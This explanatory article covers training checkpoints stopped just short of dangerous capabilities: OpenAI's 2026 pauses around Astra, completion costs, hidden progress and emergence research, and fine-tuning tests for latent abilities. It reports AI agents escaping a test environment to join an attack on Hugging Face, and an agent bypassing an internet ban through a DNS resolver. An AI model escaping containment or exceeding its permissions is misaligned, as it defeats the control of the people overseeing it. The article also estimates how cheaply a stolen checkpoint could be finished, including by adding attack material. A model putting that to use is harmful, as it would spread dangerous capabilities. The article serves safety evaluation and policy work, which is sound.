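# Model checkpoints that stop just short of a dangerous capability: testing, securing, regulating and releasing them

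## What it means to stop a training run short of a dangerous capability

Developers train a large AI model by running a program that adjusts it over weeks or months until it does well at the tasks it practises on. They can stop at any point, and one reason to stop is evidence that further training would give the model a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without help. A saved copy of the model remains after training stops, and its owner, a thief or anyone who downloads it can resume the training.

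On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a slowdown partly with this motive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was an incident in July, when AI agents under test escaped from a closed environment and hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) in Fortune. The second was early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but continued smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards.

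### How the slowdown ended

The hold lasted ten more days, until OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 with new security requirements in place. OpenAI reported the restart on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and said it would release the model soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

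So August 2026 is not a clear case of a developer stopping short, because OpenAI later judged that Astra already had the ability. The company held back runs for future versions of Astra the longest. Its conditions for restarting them concerned the security of the training environment and evidence of good behaviour, and none limited capability. The September post also links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, whereas the August post had named both causes together.

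OpenAI's wording also leaves it unclear what kind of saved model the hold produced. In August the company called the large run "planned", but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had already begun, OpenAI had a partly trained model on its servers throughout the hold. Otherwise, the closest thing to a partly trained model was the version of Astra that the run would have started from.

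A second stop followed within weeks, this time over containment. On September 20 an agent working on an information-search task, with no permission to use the internet, reached a DNS resolver (the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones) and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and attacked its own defences further. Training resumed on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the new environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found.

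In a November 30 post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They used the episode to argue for shared rules, so that cautious companies do not fall behind, as Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks, after two incidents of its own. These pauses were all temporary, and competition gives anyone holding a half-trained model a continuing reason to finish it.

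### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights. Between training sessions they are a large file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training, from which training can resume. Developers save checkpoints routinely so that they don't lose a month's work when hardware fails. They usually also save the optimiser state, a record of recent adjustments that helps the training program choose the next ones. With both files, a run resumes almost exactly where it left off, though it can also resume a little less smoothly from the weights alone. A stopped checkpoint is the last checkpoint of a run that the developer halted, or capped in advance,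 below a level of ability it considers dangerous.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model receives an enormous quantity of text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point produces a probability for every possible next token. The training program then nudges the weights so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the predictions are going. For a text of N tokens it is

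L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power L. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or so equally likely tokens.

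Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Fine-tuning continues training on a selected, usually small set of examples, such as a few thousand good answers to chemistry questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, without example answers to learn from. A grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's August hold concerned post-training, so the affected models had already been pretrained. A stopped checkpoint may write fluently and code well, and lack only practice at one kind of task.

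Developers and regulators measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of elementary calculations in it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, measures a chip's speed.) For pretraining a standard network, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × W × D,

where W is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Where only part of the network is active for each token, as in many recent models, W counts only the active part. The formula fits reinforcement learning poorly, since much of the work there goes into producing the attempts.

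### What a capability threshold looks like

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) restates the Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets it if, with no human involved, it can find flaws unknown to a system's makers and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and across many well-protected real-world systems. A model also meets it if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets.

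The threshold is described in words, so somebody has to decide whether a given model meets it. The decision on Astra took about three and a half weeks. On August 7, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the model might have met those flaws in its training data. So the company built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. While taking that test, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI wrote that it did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until after these tests.

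A developer trains a model continuously but tests it only now and then, and the tests take time to interpret. The developer can therefore only estimate that a checkpoint is just short of a dangerous capability, and the error in that estimate may be larger than the gap between the checkpoint and the threshold.

### Three ways of falling short

Two models can score equally low on a test of dangerous ability for different reasons, and those reasons affect how easily someone could raise each model's score.

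The developer may have stopped the run before the model acquired the dangerous capability. The model's weights hold whatever the training had built so far, perhaps most of the component skills, and the developer's training plan is a method for building the rest.

A developer can also suppress an ability after the model has learned it. One method is unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge the model has acquired. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a milder version, and OpenAI partly relies on it for Astra. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help that came with attempts to trick it into complying, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the ability stays in the weights. The filters and monitors that OpenAI places around the model run on the company's own systems, so a thief who copied the weights would have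 the model without them.

The last possibility is that the developer used data filtering, which means removing dangerous texts from the training data before training starts. The model may have had a complete training run and be excellent at everything else, but it lacks particular knowledge that someone who obtained the weights would have to supply.

Most experiments on how quickly a model can regain a dangerous ability start from suppressed models. Researchers try to remove some knowledge, train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns. This is called relearning, and quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was never fully removed. In a halted run, the finished ability was never in the weights, so further training has to build it. Halted runs are not necessarily safer, because a model that had almost assembled the ability could need less training than one whose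 developer had suppressed it thoroughly. Applying relearning results from suppressed models to halted runs therefore requires an argument for why they should hold there.

In practice, one model can fall into several of these categories. A developer might filter some biology texts out of the training data, halt the run early to limit the model's hacking ability, and train the model to refuse requests in both fields. One then has to ask why the model lacks a dangerous ability separately for each ability.

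### Completion cost

The amount of further compute, data and skill someone would need to bring a stopped checkpoint to the capability threshold is a better guide to its danger than its current test score, which measures only what the model can do now.

Compute is the easiest part to quantify, and the amount needed can depend far more on what sort of training is missing than on how early the run stopped. Suppose the developer of the model above, with 100 billion weights and a planned 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, halts the run nine-tenths of the way through. The last tenth would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If a rented chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, that is some 420,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1 million. If the checkpoint instead lacks only what it could learn from fine-tuning on 100 million well-chosen tokens, the missing training would take 6 × 10¹⁹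 FLOP, about 42 chip-hours, or roughly $100. The prices are illustrative, but the ten-thousand-to-one ratio between the two totals does not depend on them. Had the developer halted halfway through, the remaining pretraining would have cost only five times as much as the last tenth.

The data may be harder to get than the chips. Someone trying to finish the training needs the 100 million well-chosen tokens or, for reinforcement learning, tasks with reliable graders, which are laborious to build. They also need the skill to choose the right methods, keep a large run stable, and notice when the model has learned to exploit flaws in the grader. Compute, data and skill trade off against one another. Better data reduce the compute needed, and a published recipe reduces the skill needed. Because the three can't be combined into a single figure, a useful estimate lists them all, for example "$50,000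 of computing, public data, and one engineer who has done this before".

An estimate of what it would cost to finish the training run has to specify who would finish it. The developer has the data, the graders, the optimiser state and the staff who planned the run, so it may have to pay only for the remaining compute. A criminal group with a stolen checkpoint starts with much less, though a rival laboratory or a state may lack almost nothing. The cost of finishing from the same checkpoint also falls over time as chips get cheaper, methods improve and others publish their data.

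Several decisions about a stopped checkpoint depend on this estimate. The holder must test what the model could do after some further training as well as what it does today. A developer must decide how far below the threshold to stop, and some companies have written rules on such margins and on when to pause. The holder must also decide how securely to store the checkpoint. If completion costs $100, a thief who takes the checkpoint has in effect taken the finished model, so the two files need the same security. OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its higher-capability models while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical.

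The holder must also choose whether to keep the checkpoint or delete it. Keeping it allows training to resume later but leaves a file that could be stolen, while deleting it wastes everything spent on the run. Finally, the holder must decide whether to publish the weights, which would let anyone download and modify them. A developer can reverse a pause, as OpenAI did on August 28 and again on October 1, but it cannot recall a published file. After publication, the completion cost that matters is what the most capable person who wants to finish the training would have to pay.

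## What a stopped run may have learned without showing it

Most tests of a dangerous ability measure only whether the model succeeds, such as whether an attack works. But a network can develop much of what it needs long before it succeeds, because its answer comes out right only once the relevant parts work together and outweigh whatever else the network does with the same input. Researchers have observed this step by step, though mostly in networks far too small to be dangerous.

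### Grokking and hidden progress

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of simple arithmetic with some entries left out. The networks learned the entries they were given but at first did no better than chance on the others. After much longer training, their performance on the missing entries rose to perfect. Researchers now call this late jump grokking.

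In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of such a network to see what had happened during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind language models, to do addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those sums right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs) to get the rest right.

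The finished network adds by rotation. It turns the inputs a and b into angles wa and wb, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and combines them with trigonometric identities. It then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. The network does this for five values of k at once. The five waves all peak at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

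Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints using two measures. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five useful frequencies kept in the network's output, so it falls when the rotation method begins to work. Excluded loss is calculated on the training sums with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, restricted loss fell steadily and excluded loss rose steadily, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay (a routine setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step) removed the memorised answers.

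Stopping this run at epoch 9,000 would have left a checkpoint that failed on unseen sums but already had nearly all of the mechanism needed to compute them. A few thousand more epochs of the same training would have enabled it to solve them.

A large language model will probably not show this exact pattern. The network saw a small set of examples thousands of times, and Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappears when the training set is large enough. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on more realistic data, such as film reviews and images of digits, but usually in a weaker form.

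But hidden progress does not depend on memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave their networks fresh examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorise. Each example was a string of bits, and the network had to predict whether the number of ones in certain secret positions was odd or even. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that has found two of the three is still right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

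The error stayed at chance for a long stretch and then fell quickly. Blind search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million runs on a small version of the task did. The network's weights for the secret positions were growing throughout. Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealised network, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before success. By the time accuracy on such a skill reaches 51% instead of 50%, training is nearly over, so a developer who plans to stop at the first sign of the ability would stop with very little training left before the model acquired it.

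Whether there is a plateau also depends on the network's design. In two of the 15 designs that Barak and colleagues tried, the error fell steadily from the start.

### Looking for hidden parts

Replacing a network's last layer can reveal hidden progress. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this on networks learning addition modulo 31. At intervals during training, the study fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features, using only the training sums, and tested the result on unseen sums. In all 20 runs, the refitted version first reached 90% accuracy at step 6,500, while the network itself reached it between steps 9,631 and 11,665. The features were therefore good enough after 56% to 67% of the training the network needed to reach 90% itself. The training loss varied by less than 8% over the period in which the skill appeared, so the loss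 curve would have given little warning.

The same method failed on transformers. In all 30 runs, the refitted version reached 50% accuracy later than the network itself did, so a poor result from a refitted layer is only weak evidence that the parts are missing.

Nanda and colleagues derived their measures from the finished network, which is a worse problem for anyone holding a stopped checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the usual procedure as analysing the completed mechanism and then going back to measure earlier checkpoints. A developer who stops short has no completed mechanism to analyse, unless another model already has the ability and solves the task in the same way. Nanda and colleagues also wrote that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

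### Circuits in language models

A circuit is a group of components in a network that together carry out one function. The best-studied example in language models uses induction heads. An attention head is a component that weights earlier words by how much they matter for predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. If "Marlowe" followed "Philip" earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of "Marlowe" after the next "Philip".

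In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) searched for induction heads in published checkpoints of three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Two-thirds of the final model's induction heads were already identifiable after 2% of training in Pythia 1B, 0.8% in OLMoE and 0.3% in OLMo 1B.

Xu had only one training run of each model, and the circuits contain only three or four heads, so two-thirds can mean two heads out of three. Heads joined and left the circuit during training, so the early circuit was not simply a smaller version of the final one. The first and last circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads. Xu's search also missed some heads that contribute to copying. Disabling one OLMoE head that had never passed the test for induction cut accuracy on the copying task by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 points for similar heads chosen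 at random.

Copying also appeared early, so the skill was not dormant for most of the run. The finding matters for stopped checkpoints because it concerns a general-purpose part. In any model worth halting for its hacking ability, such parts formed long ago, and whoever resumes the training starts with them already in place.

Xu did find one sign that came before the skill. In Pythia 1B, the outputs of the strongest induction head became much more varied at about 0.5 billion tokens, but its copying pattern did not pass the threshold until 6.3 billion. Many heads with other functions show the same rise in variety, so it indicates that a head is specialising but not what it is specialising in.

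### Emergence at random times

Emergence is the point in training or scale at which performance on a task first rises above chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this point in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights. They used ten training runs for each size, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights. The tasks were simple: repeating a string, completing a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. They counted a skill as present once the model's most probable next token was correct.

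Runs of the same size acquired the same skill at widely different points, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average and more reliably, and all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million weights learned to repeat the string.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what a model was missing just before it could do a task. They recorded which tokens the attention heads attended to in the first checkpoint that could do the task. They then forced up to 16 heads in the previous checkpoint, which could not do it, to attend to the same tokens. This recovered most of the skill, so the previous checkpoint already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

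For most of a 143,000-step Pythia run, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the training. At the earlier illustrative price of about $10 million for a full pretraining run, training from one checkpoint to the next would cost about $70,000.

These results make it hard to plan a stop "just before" a capability. A developer cannot name the step in advance, because the skill would appear at a different step in a rehearsal with a different seed. Rehearsing on a smaller model is worse, since smaller models tend to acquire skills later, so the developer would probably stop too late. The developer could train until the skill appears and go back one checkpoint, but that checkpoint would need less further training to gain the skill than almost any other in the run. Short fine-tuning may reveal a skill that is about to emerge, though the developer has to know which skill to look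 for.

In experiments by Barak and colleagues, how long a network took to succeed depended heavily on its random starting weights and much less on which examples it happened to see afterwards. If that holds for larger models, a thief who resumed training a checkpoint on different data of the same kind would reach the skill after about as much further training as the developer would have needed.

No one knows how far this kind of randomness extends to dangerous abilities. Baherwani and colleagues studied small models and simple tasks, mostly with one prompt per task. They found a clue about when learning becomes abrupt by using artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. Learning was smooth when the network had to search a short context. As they lengthened the context, the loss stayed flat for longer and then dropped suddenly, until at the greatest length the networks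 made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right places, the networks learned that longest version in under 1,000 steps. Knowing what a stopped checkpoint is missing could therefore save someone a great deal of compute in completing it.

### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

According to Baherwani and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergence is a mirage created by metrics that jump. Suppose a model must get all 500 steps of a task right, and errors are independent. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰⁰. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lifts the success rate on the whole task from 0.7% to 61%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill has improved gradually, and anyone measuring p would have expected the jump.

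Baherwani and colleagues reply that they also measured the probability the model gave to the right next token. That probability is continuous and doesn't depend on a chain of steps, yet it still jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The reply is good but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a probability can rise a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and still look like zero on an ordinary plot. A logarithmic scale is a fairer test. The secret-positions task provides a stronger answer, because the loss there usually stays flat along with the error. Changing the scale would not help, since a learner that knows only some of the positions can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half.

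Both sides are probably right, but about different tests. The objection applies well to long tasks for AI agents, and a developer should score these step by step, because a steady rise in the success rate per step gives advance warning. Single skills, however, can appear abruptly on any measure of behaviour. Averages may hide this. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model learned different examples of the same task at different times, so the average score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions can rise smoothly while the model's answers to individual questions change suddenly.

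Even if the underlying skill improves smoothly, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters when harm requires all 500 steps of a task to succeed. A checkpoint that gets each step right 99% of the time looks harmless on the full task but may need little further training to become dangerous.

### What a short cooldown adds

A stopped checkpoint can also underperform because the learning rate was still high when training ended. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Large steps make faster progress, but they keep the weights bouncing around the best nearby values. Developers therefore reduce the rate towards zero at the end of pretraining, a phase they call cooldown or decay. In one common schedule, the rate stays constant until then. If a run stops before the cooldown, its checkpoint scores worse than it would after a little more training at a falling rate.

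*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) measures how long the cooldown must be to match the older cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run. A cooldown over the last 10% to 20% of steps matched it. On a longer run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown over the last 5% nearly matched it. The loss fell sharply during the cooldown, as did the error on some but not all benchmarks.

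The same experiments suggest that little of this gain is new learning. Along a straight line from the weights before the cooldown to the weights after it, the experimenters found that the loss fell smoothly all the way. The weights seem to settle into a valley of low loss that they had already reached before the cooldown.

If so, averaging several recent checkpoints should cancel much of the bouncing without further training, and it does. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on an open model from Nvidia, gives the clearest figures. Nvidia trained the model on 25 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate over the last 5 trillion. Before this cooldown, averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher on benchmarks than raw ones. The gap narrowed during the cooldown and had largely closed by the end. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that averaged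 checkpoints from the constant-rate phase perform about as well as models that have had a cooldown. In the smaller 2024 experiments, averaging helped a lot but did not quite match a real cooldown.

For the $10 million run, a cooldown of 5% to 20% would cost $0.5 million to $2 million. Averaging costs almost nothing but requires several checkpoints, so a developer who stores the last ten together makes the cheaper method available to anyone who steals them. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that, for one of the best-performing schedules, discarding the optimiser state before the cooldown makes the result only slightly worse.

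Developers often change the training data during the cooldown too, which makes it a form of fine-tuning. Someone finishing a stolen checkpoint could add material on attacks or pathogens during this phase and teach the model something new.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) cites work by Yano and colleagues in which models that had a cooldown did better on pretraining measures but worse after fine-tuning than models that had none. A checkpoint halted at a high learning rate may therefore score lower than one that has had a cooldown, yet be more useful to someone who intends to train it further. Before concluding that such a checkpoint is below a threshold, its developer should at least test a copy with averaged weights, and preferably a copy that has had a cooldown.

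### What cannot lie dormant

Some information cannot be hidden in the weights because training never put it there. For example, a random ten-digit code takes about 33 bits to specify, and if it appears nowhere in the training data, no reorganisation inside the network will supply those bits. The same is true of the arbitrary details of an unpublished laboratory protocol, but the model might work out details that follow from chemistry it has learned.

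Skills that grow steadily with data are less likely to surprise testers. When a model learns a rare language, for example, each text adds some vocabulary and grammar, and a broad test detects the improvement as it happens. Small pieces of such a skill may still be learned suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues favour a theory in which a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps at different times. If a broad ability consists of thousands of such pieces, a few may be about to appear in any checkpoint, but they can add only a little to the total.

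Direct evidence on where these limits lie is scarce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. This suggests that a short fine-tune will help a checkpoint much more if it already has the relevant circuits. The paper lists predicting which abilities fine-tuning could bring out as an open problem.

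### Which dangerous abilities fit which mechanism

None of these experiments followed a dangerous ability through training, so matching the two is a matter of judgement.

Finding a serious flaw in a large program seems to be the skill a model is most likely to build up without showing it. The relevant lines may be few and far apart, much like the long, sparse searches that made learning abrupt in the artificial tasks. Noticing one of two interacting errors may not help until the model notices the other. Progress in turning the flaw into a working attack is easier to track, because testers can give credit for visible steps such as a crash or a leaked memory address.

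Random variation in when a model learns a skill should matter most when that skill is the only one missing. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking requires success across many well-protected systems, so luck with individual skills should partly average out. A narrower threshold, such as breaking one kind of encryption software, would be more affected by this variation.

The metric objection applies to long autonomous operations, such as running an attack for days or copying a model to outside servers and keeping it running there, because a score on full operations doesn't show how reliable the model is at each step. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may raise that reliability further, so a halted model's near-zero score is a poor guide to how much more training it would need to complete such operations.

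The cooldown gain is the least selective, since it can affect any ability that pretraining builds. On a biology test with a fixed pass mark, a gain of a few points matters more if the checkpoint has just missed the mark than if it is far below it.

Biological and chemical weapons capabilities probably fall into both categories. A model that has never seen a particular enhancement method or an unpublished production detail has no hidden knowledge of it. But diagnosing why an experiment failed combines general knowledge with reasoning over many clues, and a halted model could be close to doing it well. Persuasion seems more likely to improve steadily, with each improvement visible in ordinary tests.

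## Testing a stopped checkpoint with short fine-tuning

A developer who suspects that a checkpoint already has most of a dangerous ability can train a copy on relevant examples and test it. If the ability appears after, say, 400 examples, anyone with the weights and similar examples could produce it too. If it doesn't appear, the developer knows only that this much training, done this way, was not enough.

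Fine-tuning a single copy shows only whether the ability appears. If the developer fine-tunes several checkpoints on different amounts of data, it can also use the trend to estimate how much more training the ability needs.

### The procedure

1. Choose a task that represents the dangerous ability and has answers that a program can check. Divide the examples into a training set and a test set.
2. Take at least six checkpoints from across the run and measure the loss of each on the same held-out text.
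3. Fine-tune separate copies of every checkpoint on random subsets of the training set, starting with perhaps 100 examples and doubling until the set runs out. Draw each subset twice, because a lucky draw can change the result.
4. Score all the copies. For each amount of data, note the loss at which the score first rises above chance.
5. Fit a curve to show how that loss changes with the amount of data, and extend it down to the five or so examples that a user might put in a prompt.

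The low end of the curve predicts when the model will manage the task without fine-tuning. For a stopped checkpoint, the middle of the curve matters more because it shows how many examples would give the checkpoint the ability now.

The computing is cheap. For the earlier illustrative model with 100 billion weights, three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would cost $16 at the same prices. Running the whole procedure on eight checkpoints would cost a few hundred dollars, plus scoring the copies. The examples would cost more than the computing. OpenAI built its second hacking test for Astra from 20 flaws, and a tester would need hundreds more for training alone. The tuned copies may also have the ability that the developer stopped training to avoid, so they need at least as much protection as the checkpoint.

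### The emergence law

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed this procedure to predict abilities that no available model had yet shown. They used the 3, 7 and 13 billion-weight models from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with public checkpoints from throughout training. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model stayed at or very near chance on four standard tests throughout training, while the larger two scored above chance on all four by the end. The team could therefore fit its curve to the smallest model alone and check the forecast against the larger two.

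The prompted models scored at chance until their loss fell to a certain threshold, then improved steadily as it fell further. Fine-tuned models followed the same pattern but began improving at a higher loss, which means in weaker models. More fine-tuning data raised this threshold further. Models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores, so checkpoints from one small training run could stand in for a series of models.

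For a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, Snell and colleagues describe the score as

Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the checkpoint's loss and B is the score at chance. E is the elbow, the loss at which the score begins to rise. A is the number of points the score gains for each nat (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) that the loss falls below the elbow. To let the elbow move with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, they use

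E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

and substitute it into the first formula:

Perf = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B.

A computer search finds the values of A, B, k, α and C that best fit all the scores at once, with extra weight on the smallest sets of data. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt, between five and seven here, then gives the predicted elbow for an untuned model. Another version of the fit adds a small constant for tuned models, because tuning teaches shortcuts. For example, always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6%.

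| Test | What it asks for | True elbow (nats) | Predicted elbow (nats) | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice academic knowledge | 1.814 | 1.855 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 1.984 | 2.006 | 3.9× |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 1.833 | 1.769 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice common sense | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.9× |

All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true value, the margin that counted as success. For the last column, Snell and colleagues left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method still worked. On MMLU, the method worked with models trained with less than a quarter of the compute used for the first model to score above chance.

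### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a fit using natural logarithms gives k = 0.01, α = 1.5 and C = 1.80. The stopped checkpoint has a loss of 1.95, chance is 2%, and A is 200 percentage points per nat.

With 10 examples, log D is 2.303. Raised to the power 1.5 it is 3.49, so the elbow is 1.80 + 0.035 = 1.835. The checkpoint's loss is higher than that, so the formula gives a score at chance and the model looks incapable. The same steps for other amounts of data give:

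| Examples | Elbow (nats) | Score at loss 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.835 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.899 | 2% |
| 440 | 1.950 | 2%, about to rise |
| 1,000 | 1.982 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 2.080 | 28% |

To find the crossing point directly, solve E(D) = L for D:

D = exp[((L − C) / k)^(1/α)] = exp(15^(2/3)) ≈ 440.

A tester who gave up after 100 examples would have found nothing, though the ability was a few hundred examples away.

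An error of 0.1 nats in the fitted value of C, small enough for the forecast to count as successful, changes the estimated number of examples more than tenfold in either direction. If C were 1.90, about 19 examples would be enough, and if it were 1.70, it would take about 5,200. A developer who wants to know the crossing point should tune the checkpoint on 200, 400 and 800 examples and test it after each run, using the fitted law only to choose where to start.

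The score has also only begun to rise at the elbow. If the capability threshold corresponded to a score of 50%, reaching it would take around 100,000 examples under this law. That figure is even less certain, because Snell and colleagues designed the law to locate the elbow, not to predict how scores grow beyond it.

### How early and how reliably it predicts

In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, a margin of 0.1 nats corresponded to about 2.6 times the compute. Snell and colleagues read the models' losses off a published chart as 1.675 for the version with 13 billion weights and 1.575 for the one with 34 billion, after the same number of training tokens. If OpenLLaMA is similar, the permitted error is as large as the whole lead on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

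The stated uncertainty is also too narrow. For each test, Snell and colleagues calculated a range meant to contain the true elbow 90% of the time, but the true elbow fell outside the range for two of the four tests, MMLU and CoLA. On CoLA, the range was 1.712 to 1.804 and the true elbow was 1.833. The ability therefore appeared in weaker models than predicted, and a developer who relied on such a range would stop training too late.

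Some fits become much less accurate with less data. Without the two smallest sets of fine-tuning examples, the error on CoLA grew from 0.064 to 0.634 nats. Leaving out only the most advanced checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985. On the same test, one random draw of examples gave an error of 0.035 and another gave 1.557. The smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models differ by only 0.25 nats, so errors this large make a forecast useless. GSM8K was much less affected, and nobody has explained why some tasks are less sensitive than others.

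Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems. Even the LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion weights solved only 0.16% of them at the first attempt. Fine-tuning moved the elbow there too. Their law predicts that an untuned LLaMA 2 would begin to solve the problems at around 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because no LLaMA 2 model of that size exists.

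Under the law, loss determines when an ability appears, but Baherwani and colleagues found that random variation in the starting weights also matters. Snell and colleagues tested the law on large sets of questions, where this variation averages out. A forecast for one specific skill could be far off for any particular run.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when a skill will appear in each training run from a known precursor inside the network, without fine-tuning. In 30 small transformers with identical settings, the time at which an attention head began attending to the previous token predicted when copying by induction would appear, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. Across 80 runs, the precursor usually formed about 84% of the way to the step at which the skill appeared, so a developer who saw it form at step 10,000 would expect the skill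 at about step 11,900. Howe limits the claim to small models and skills with known precursors, which excludes skills as broad as finding flaws in software.

### The same effect in other models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) adds to the OpenLLaMA evidence that fine-tuning moves the elbow. It covers 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and is mainly about comparing models fairly, since newer ones may score higher because their developers included more test-like material in training. Among models from before November 2023, MMLU scores rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pretraining. Fine-tuning on 6,400 practice questions lowered this to 5.6 × 10²¹, on 16,000 to 1.1 × 10²¹, and on 64,000 to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a 23-fold reduction. The practice questions came from other multiple-choice tests, so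 the models had not just memorised MMLU.

A developer could therefore stop a training run at a twentieth of the compute models need to score above chance when prompted, and still have a model that scores above chance after modest fine-tuning.

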